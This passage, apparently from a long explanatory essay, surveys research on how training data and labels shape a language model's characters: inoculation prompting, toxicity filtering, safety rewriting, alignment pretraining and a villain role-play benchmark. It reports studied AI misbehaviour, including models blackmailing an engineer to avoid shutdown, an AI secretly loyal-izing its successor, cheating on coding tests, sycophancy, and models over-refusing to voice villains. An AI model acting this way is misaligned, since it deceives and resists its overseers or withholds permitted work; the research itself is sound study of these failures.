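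The same model also avoids some text even when the assistant isn't the speaker. Given the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat template, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. A base model would be expected to continue the list. So post-training can restrict what a model writes in every voice, as well as select a voice. This is desirable for anthrax instructions, but it would be a problem for a novelist who wanted a convincing Victor.

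### One model for several characters

If training on one speaker affects how a model writes the others, a developer might prefer to train a separate model for each speaker. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive Learning*, tried this with scripts from the television comedy *Friends*. They trained one model for each of the six main characters and compared them with a single model for everyone. The shared model's output was closer to the real lines in word overlap, scoring 8.14 against 7.33 for the separate models.

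This doesn't show that sharing is better. The shared model also had contrastive learning, extra training that taught it to tell each character's lines from the others', and each separate model had only about a sixth of the data. Hu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary shared model alongside the six separate ones. The closest they came was a shared model without contrastive learning, which scored 4.92 in their main comparison, well below the separate models, although that test also included minor characters.

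Other results from the study support the narrower claim that a model learns a character partly by contrast with the people around him. A model trained on Victor alone, for example, wouldn't learn which of his lines Ines wouldn't say. When Hu and colleagues stopped using other speakers' lines from the same conversation as contrasts in the second stage of training, the shared model's score fell from 8.14 to 6.93. The full version also scored 8.11 on characters who were rare or absent in training, so it wasn't relying only on memorising the six stars.

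Predicting which character will speak next is harder than telling characters apart. For *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) collected about 11,000 conversations in which three people played characters in a fantasy game and could send a message at any time. They then trained models to predict the next speaker, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

| What the model has to go on | Best accuracy |
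|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 54.4% |
| The conversation so far and the next line, without its speaker's name | 85.0% |

In the earlier formula for a mixture of speakers, the first row concerns the weights on the speakers and the second how much a line reveals about who said it. Wei and colleagues also had the model decide for each character in turn whether to talk or stay silent, but this scored about 36 per cent, little better than guessing. These models are small and old. The low first figure may also reflect the task, because it is hard for anyone to predict which of three people will speak next when they can interrupt one another, and the study gives no human score. A chat template avoids the problem by making the two sides take turns.

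### Labels for sources and for good and bad text

A speaker tag says who is talking. Developers can also add labels that say where a text comes from or how to take it. Keskar and colleagues did the first in CTRL (2019), an early language model that read a code before each document, often the name of a website or a kind of source. A user could then ask for text in the style of that source. The codes also worked in reverse, since by Bayes' rule the model could rank the sources most likely to have produced a given passage:

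P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) · P(source)

In a 2024 study with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing junk text into the training data greatly reduced the number of facts a model retained, and that putting a source name at the start of documents reversed much of this loss. The model could learn which names came before facts worth storing.

A source name applies to a whole document, however, so it helps distinguish authors more than speakers. A reliable newspaper may quote people who lie, and putting its name in front of the article would mark their words as reliable as much as the reporter's.

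Control tokens can also label shorter stretches of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues used an automatic judge to score each short segment of the training text, for example for toxic language, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model still trained on the bad segments, but as examples of what follows the "bad" token. When they put the "good" token first at test time, the model produced far less toxic text than one trained without labels. Maini and colleagues took up the idea in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues sum up both studies as showing that explanatory labels during pretraining can improve a model's later behaviour.

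The labels are only as good as the judge that assigns them. Victor's "They are safe" is polite, so a judge of toxic language would mark it as good. To mark it as bad, the judge would have to read the narrator's sentence about the poison and work out that Victor is lying. A judge of toxic language might also mark a detective's angry speech as bad, even if the author approves of it. A token for each segment can therefore follow the speaker only if somebody has already worked out who is speaking and whether the author endorses him.

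### Asking for the bad behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the label is a plain-language instruction. Before fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, the developer adds an instruction to each example that asks for that behaviour, and then removes the instruction when people use the model. Two groups, Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, published the idea in the same month of 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

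In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples and left it out at test time, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

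They then used fine-tuning data that normally causes emergent misalignment, such as insecure code. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, though the model still learned the narrow habit of writing insecure code. The wording had to describe the behaviour, as a very similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect.

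Wichers and colleagues tested four other faults: cheating on coding tests, relying on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using a different prompt in training.

### Two explanations

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the words are to the model. The instruction makes the words more likely before training, so the loss changes the weights less, as it does when a model is trained to pretend that a false claim is true. Wichers and colleagues found support for this explanation. In four cases, they measured how strongly each instruction elicited the fault before training and how well training with it prevented the fault. The correlations between the two ranged from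 0.57 to 0.90.

But in a fifth case, which used a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, none of the prompts made the model cheat on the coding tests before training, yet they still protected it. So surprise before training can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model learns early in training to connect the cheating with an instruction that describes it, and further training then does less to teach it a general habit.

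Marks and colleagues attribute the effect to what a training example suggests about the assistant. In their analogy, a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, an assistant that writes insecure code seems malicious if nobody asked for it and obedient if the user did.

The difference can be large, as with the invented advisers from the discussion of emergent misalignment. The malicious adviser started with a probability of 0.005, and one harmful answer about car brakes raised it to 0.22. Suppose instead that the user asks for a harmful answer, and the expert and the careless adviser each comply 70 per cent of the time and the malicious one 80 per cent. The same answer then raises the malicious adviser's probability only to about 0.006.

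The two explanations are more similar than they seem, because an answer that every persona would give is both unsurprising and uninformative. Tan's most effective prompt is harder to reconcile with the second explanation, because it explicitly describes the assistant as evil rather than making it innocent. The school-play comparison still works only if we also assume that the model treats this description as assigning a part for one conversation.

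### The villain's frame

Inoculation resembles what a novelist does. Once the narrator has said that Victor picked deadly mushrooms to poison his guests, readers expect him to lie about them. They take the lie as evidence about Victor more than about how people generally talk about mushrooms. In both cases, the surrounding text explains the bad content, so the model has less reason to change what it does elsewhere.

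One of Tan's experiments comes close to this using only names. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. Adding "You are Alice" was much less effective at limiting the spread of capitals, and they couldn't explain why. So a name can work as a frame once the model knows how that character behaves, though not reliably. A famous villain's name might do the same for his lines.

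The comparison fails in several ways. An inoculation prompt always comes before the behaviour, and only earlier text can make a word less surprising to the model. If a novel reveals in its last chapter that a charming host was a murderer, that doesn't reduce how much training on his lies in the second chapter changes the model.

A frame also has to make the words expected, and disapproval alone may not do that. "He was a liar, and this is what he told them" makes a lie expected, but a heading that condemns lying in general doesn't, and warnings that a document is false protected models poorly against plausible claims. Instructions that seem to ask for the same thing can also differ in effect. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports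 that prompts for bad behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which is close to what a novelist asks of a character, though authors choose their words for readers and don't test them on models.

Victor's lines also carry his name, while an inoculated reply sits in the assistant's turn, after the assistant's marker. Training on Victor's lines should therefore be safer, since his conduct affects a user only if the model carries it over to the assistant. The assistant already produces the inoculated behaviour in training, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model very rarely misbehaved broadly without any prompt, but that prompts about the security of its code could still make it do so.

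Finally, both groups fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining, so the models had learned what an evil assistant or a cheat was before they saw the instruction. A model in pretraining is still learning the words that make up the frame, such as "myth" and "allegedly", so early on the frame gives it little information. Korbak's control tokens were present throughout pretraining and are closer to the novelist's case in this respect, but a single token for "bad" gives the model far less information than a narrator does.

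## Removing, rewriting or adding characters in the training text

A developer who doubts that a novel's framing will keep a model from learning Victor's behaviour can change the text before pretraining. The developer could remove Victor, have another model rewrite the scene to explain the danger, or leave the scene alone and add text about characters who behave better.

### Removing them

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora. To filter out toxic text, they removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic language but did worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic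 language. When the least toxic documents were removed instead, performance improved on some tasks.

A toxicity filter is especially likely to remove books, which had the highest toxicity scores of any source in The Pile, although their text was also readable and of high quality. Because the score covers a whole document, the filter may remove an entire novel for a murderer's foul language, including the narration that condemns him. Books and varied web pages also helped the models more than other sources did.

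Filtering may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure how entangled feature i is by its largest overlap with any other feature:

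Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Steering the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from slang, which makes its writing worse. With an overlap of 0.3, the same steering harms the writing much less. Li and colleagues propose that a feature rare in the training text has to share directions with more common ones, and that more examples give it a clearer direction of its own.

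They first tested this on a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve features. When they gave it more data containing the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell sharply, towards the level of the rest. In Olmo-1B, they compared toxicity probes on the clean model and on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text. Average accuracy was only about one point higher with the 4chan text, but probes on more attention heads reached high accuracy, and a developer would steer those heads.

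The table shows how toxic the models' output was on prompts about minority groups and other targets of abuse, before and after correction. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a correction damages the model's general ability.

| Training text | Correction | Toxicity (0 to 100) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
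| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference alignment | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference alignment | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it, with about the same side effects. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead of steering, its advantage was much smaller, with a toxicity score of 37.6 against 39.3. When 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the clean one.

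These models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the best share for a large model could be quite different. The result also transfers poorly to Victor, because posters on 4chan mostly speak for themselves, with no narrator to say what they are, and because abuse is visible in the words whereas a lie often isn't. The experiment is a good argument against filtering out all abusive language, but it gives little evidence about whether a corpus needs liars.

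### Rewriting the scene

Rewriting keeps the subject and changes how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for potential harm and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite risky ones as podcasts, classroom lessons and similar formats that explain why the material is sensitive, producing more than 100 billion tokens. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with hardly any comment. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains the racism behind it. Rewriting can therefore create new speakers who say what the author wants the reader to think.

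Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into short essays on ethics, which they call moral education.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several mixtures and gave each the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, every model refused nearly all such requests. Because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training, they then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and counted how often each complied with harmful requests.

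| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all the risky pages made the model less safe than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Training on rewritten pages brought the attack success rate about ten points below that of the model trained without the risky pages. The rate fell to about 8 per cent when the developers also put a warning tag in unsafe passages and steered the model away from text likely to lead to the tag.

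The refusals and the essays account for more than half of the fall from 43.8 to 20.0, and they are closer to adding good characters than to rewriting bad ones. No control had a model rewrite the same pages in the same formats without explaining the harm, so some of the benefit could come from the formats or the extra text. Compliance with harmful requests is also different from honesty, since a model could refuse to explain how to poison someone and still tell a user that death cap mushrooms are safe to eat.

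The rewriting instructions would be a problem for fiction because they require every sentence to be safe even when read alone. Victor's "They are safe" can't meet that condition, so a rewriter would have to cut the line or turn it into something like "Victor falsely told his guests that the mushrooms were harmless." This version reports the lie in the narrator's words, so a model trained on it would learn that poisoners lie to their guests but get no practice at predicting how they sound when they lie.

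### Adding better characters

The largest controlled experiment on adding characters concerns AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to expect bad behaviour of AIs from the stories, news and safety research that describe it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and compared four versions:

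- one trained on the ordinary text;
- one trained on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, including villains like HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the documents;
- one with an extra 1 per cent of machine-written documents about AIs that behave badly;
- one with an extra 1 per cent about AIs that behave well in the same situations.

The added documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on questions whose scenarios the added documents covered, before and after the models received the same post-training. The last column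 gives the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% | 48% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 21% | not given |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 9% | 45% |

The post-training column shows results with a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that prompt, the model trained on text about good AIs made the bad choice 13 per cent of the time, so post-training had slightly undone the effect. On questions from a safety textbook, which no documents were written to match, adding text about good AIs still cut the base model's rate of bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while adding text about bad AIs left it at 40.

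The third row is unexpected because the model trained on misbehaving AIs did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li's result may explain this, since early examples of a fault might make the fault easier to find and suppress in post-training. The timing seems to matter, because the same kind of documents did lasting harm when they appeared only in the last 1 per cent of base training. That model made the bad choice 74 per cent of the time before post-training and 43 per cent afterwards. Good documents added only at that late stage still worked. The model trained on them made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time after post-training and had a smaller loss on the ability tests.

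These results call for caution. Each version was trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and the models chose between two ready-made answers rather than carrying out a task. The same post-training recipe is also weaker than what large developers use. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, which had far more training and none of these documents, made the bad choice 8 and 13 per cent of the time. The good documents also did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on harmful examples.

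An attempt to repeat the result on a stronger model only partly succeeded. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice's good documents, a second on the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about maths, code and other questions, with no safety training. On Tice's questions, the three ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all did much better than Tice's models. In tests based on realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

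OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help later training correct them. The experiment was preliminary and added the documents only after pretraining, without mixing in other text, so it tested a version of the method that takes less compute than Tice's main one.

### Stories about a good AI

Tice and colleagues' most effective documents resemble the test questions. They describe an AI facing a dilemma, what it does and why it rejects the alternative. Two looser kinds of fiction did much worse: public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Tice and colleagues suggest that plot and scenery take up most of the tokens in a novel, and that a model of this size may not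 be able to apply lessons from an ordinary adventure to a crisis.

Anthropic has had better results with stories. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, because its safety training had hardly covered situations where it acts as an agent. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

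They therefore had a model write stories about an AI that follows the constitution, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants Claude to have. Fine-tuning a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat training, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories in which the character handles difficult conversations calmly and sets boundaries reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Models trained on the constitution documents also kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

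Kutasov and colleagues think fiction is useful because the stories narrate the character's reasons as well as its actions. A separate experiment also suggests that reasons matter. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave reduced the failure rate only from 22 to 15 per cent, but the rate fell to about 3 per cent when the replies also discussed the ethics of the choice.

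But stories may not be the most efficient way to teach this. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models.

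The three sets of results may be consistent if added characters influence the assistant only when later training leads it to resemble them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's post-training deliberately left out safety. This explanation is a guess, because the teams also used different models, documents and tests.

### What goes with the villains

A model trained on a corpus without villains would probably write them badly. Models trained on ordinary corpora already have trouble with them. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark in which a model plays characters from existing stories. It has 200 characters at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt describes the model as an expert actor and gives details of the character and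 the scene.

Another language model then lists every line or action that doesn't fit the character and rates each fault from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·Dₘ + 0.15·T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. A portrayal with two faults, rated 4 and 2, and six turns would score 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5.

| Kind of character | Average score |
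|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models already do worse when a character is selfish but not malicious. Letting a model reason first didn't help. In one scene, two scheming immortals, Maeve and Erawan, should try to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats.

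Yi and colleagues blame villains' low scores on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. Their best evidence is that deceitful, hypocritical and selfish villains lost the most points among the common villainous traits. But loyal paragons had a higher average penalty than cruel villains (3.43 against 3.33), which honesty training can hardly explain. The ranking of models is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.1, from a family that Yi and colleagues cite as an example of strong safety training, came sixteenth out of eighteen, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower, and nobody measured how much safety training any of the models had.

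The benchmark includes no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the drop. Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection Yi and colleagues drew their test from. If villains are as scarce in training text, the drop may come from a lack of examples. The judge was also a post-trained model and might misjudge what a good manipulator would say. Running a base model and its post-trained version through the same scenes would separate these explanations. The drop fits the earlier finding that post-trained models predict text less well than their base models, and it would be surprising if post-training played no part.

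### Portraying a liar and being disposed to lie

A model can portray a liar if it writes what the liar would say whenever the text establishes that he is speaking. It is disposed to lie if it deceives its own user when no such character is speaking. A model can have either trait without the other. A good model would have Victor call the mushrooms safe nine times out of ten but tell a worried user the truth every time. A model that writes villains badly might still mislead its user.

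Moral RolePlay measures how well a model portrays characters, while Tice's questions measure something closer to the model's own disposition. None of these studies measured both in the same model, so any conclusion about which method keeps portrayal separate from disposition has to rest partly on how the methods work.

Of these methods, removing toxic text is the worst for portraying bad speakers, because it takes away examples that a model needs to portray them and probably to recognise them. In Maini's experiment, it also made the model's own conduct worse. Tice's filter improved conduct, but it removed discussion of AI and left human villains like Victor in place. Li and colleagues kept the toxic text and steered the model against it. Steering changes the activations whoever is speaking, so it would make a foul-mouthed character polite along with the assistant unless the developer switched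 it off for fiction.

Rewriting keeps the knowledge about villains but replaces their voices with a teacher's. Adding good characters leaves the villains' scenes unchanged and alters the model's predictions about one kind of speaker, the AI assistant. In the persona selection model, this raises the starting weight on good personas for that role without deleting the others. Tice's results suggest that a developer who adds good characters gains little by also filtering. After post-training, the model with both treatments made the bad choice 7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with only the added documents. Many of the added documents also show the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, so the model also learns what temptation looks like.

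Adding characters is therefore the best candidate, although nobody has checked whether Tice's models still write convincing villains, human or artificial. It can also fail by teaching a model to portray a good character without becoming one. Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's models, after training on documents about the constitution, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.
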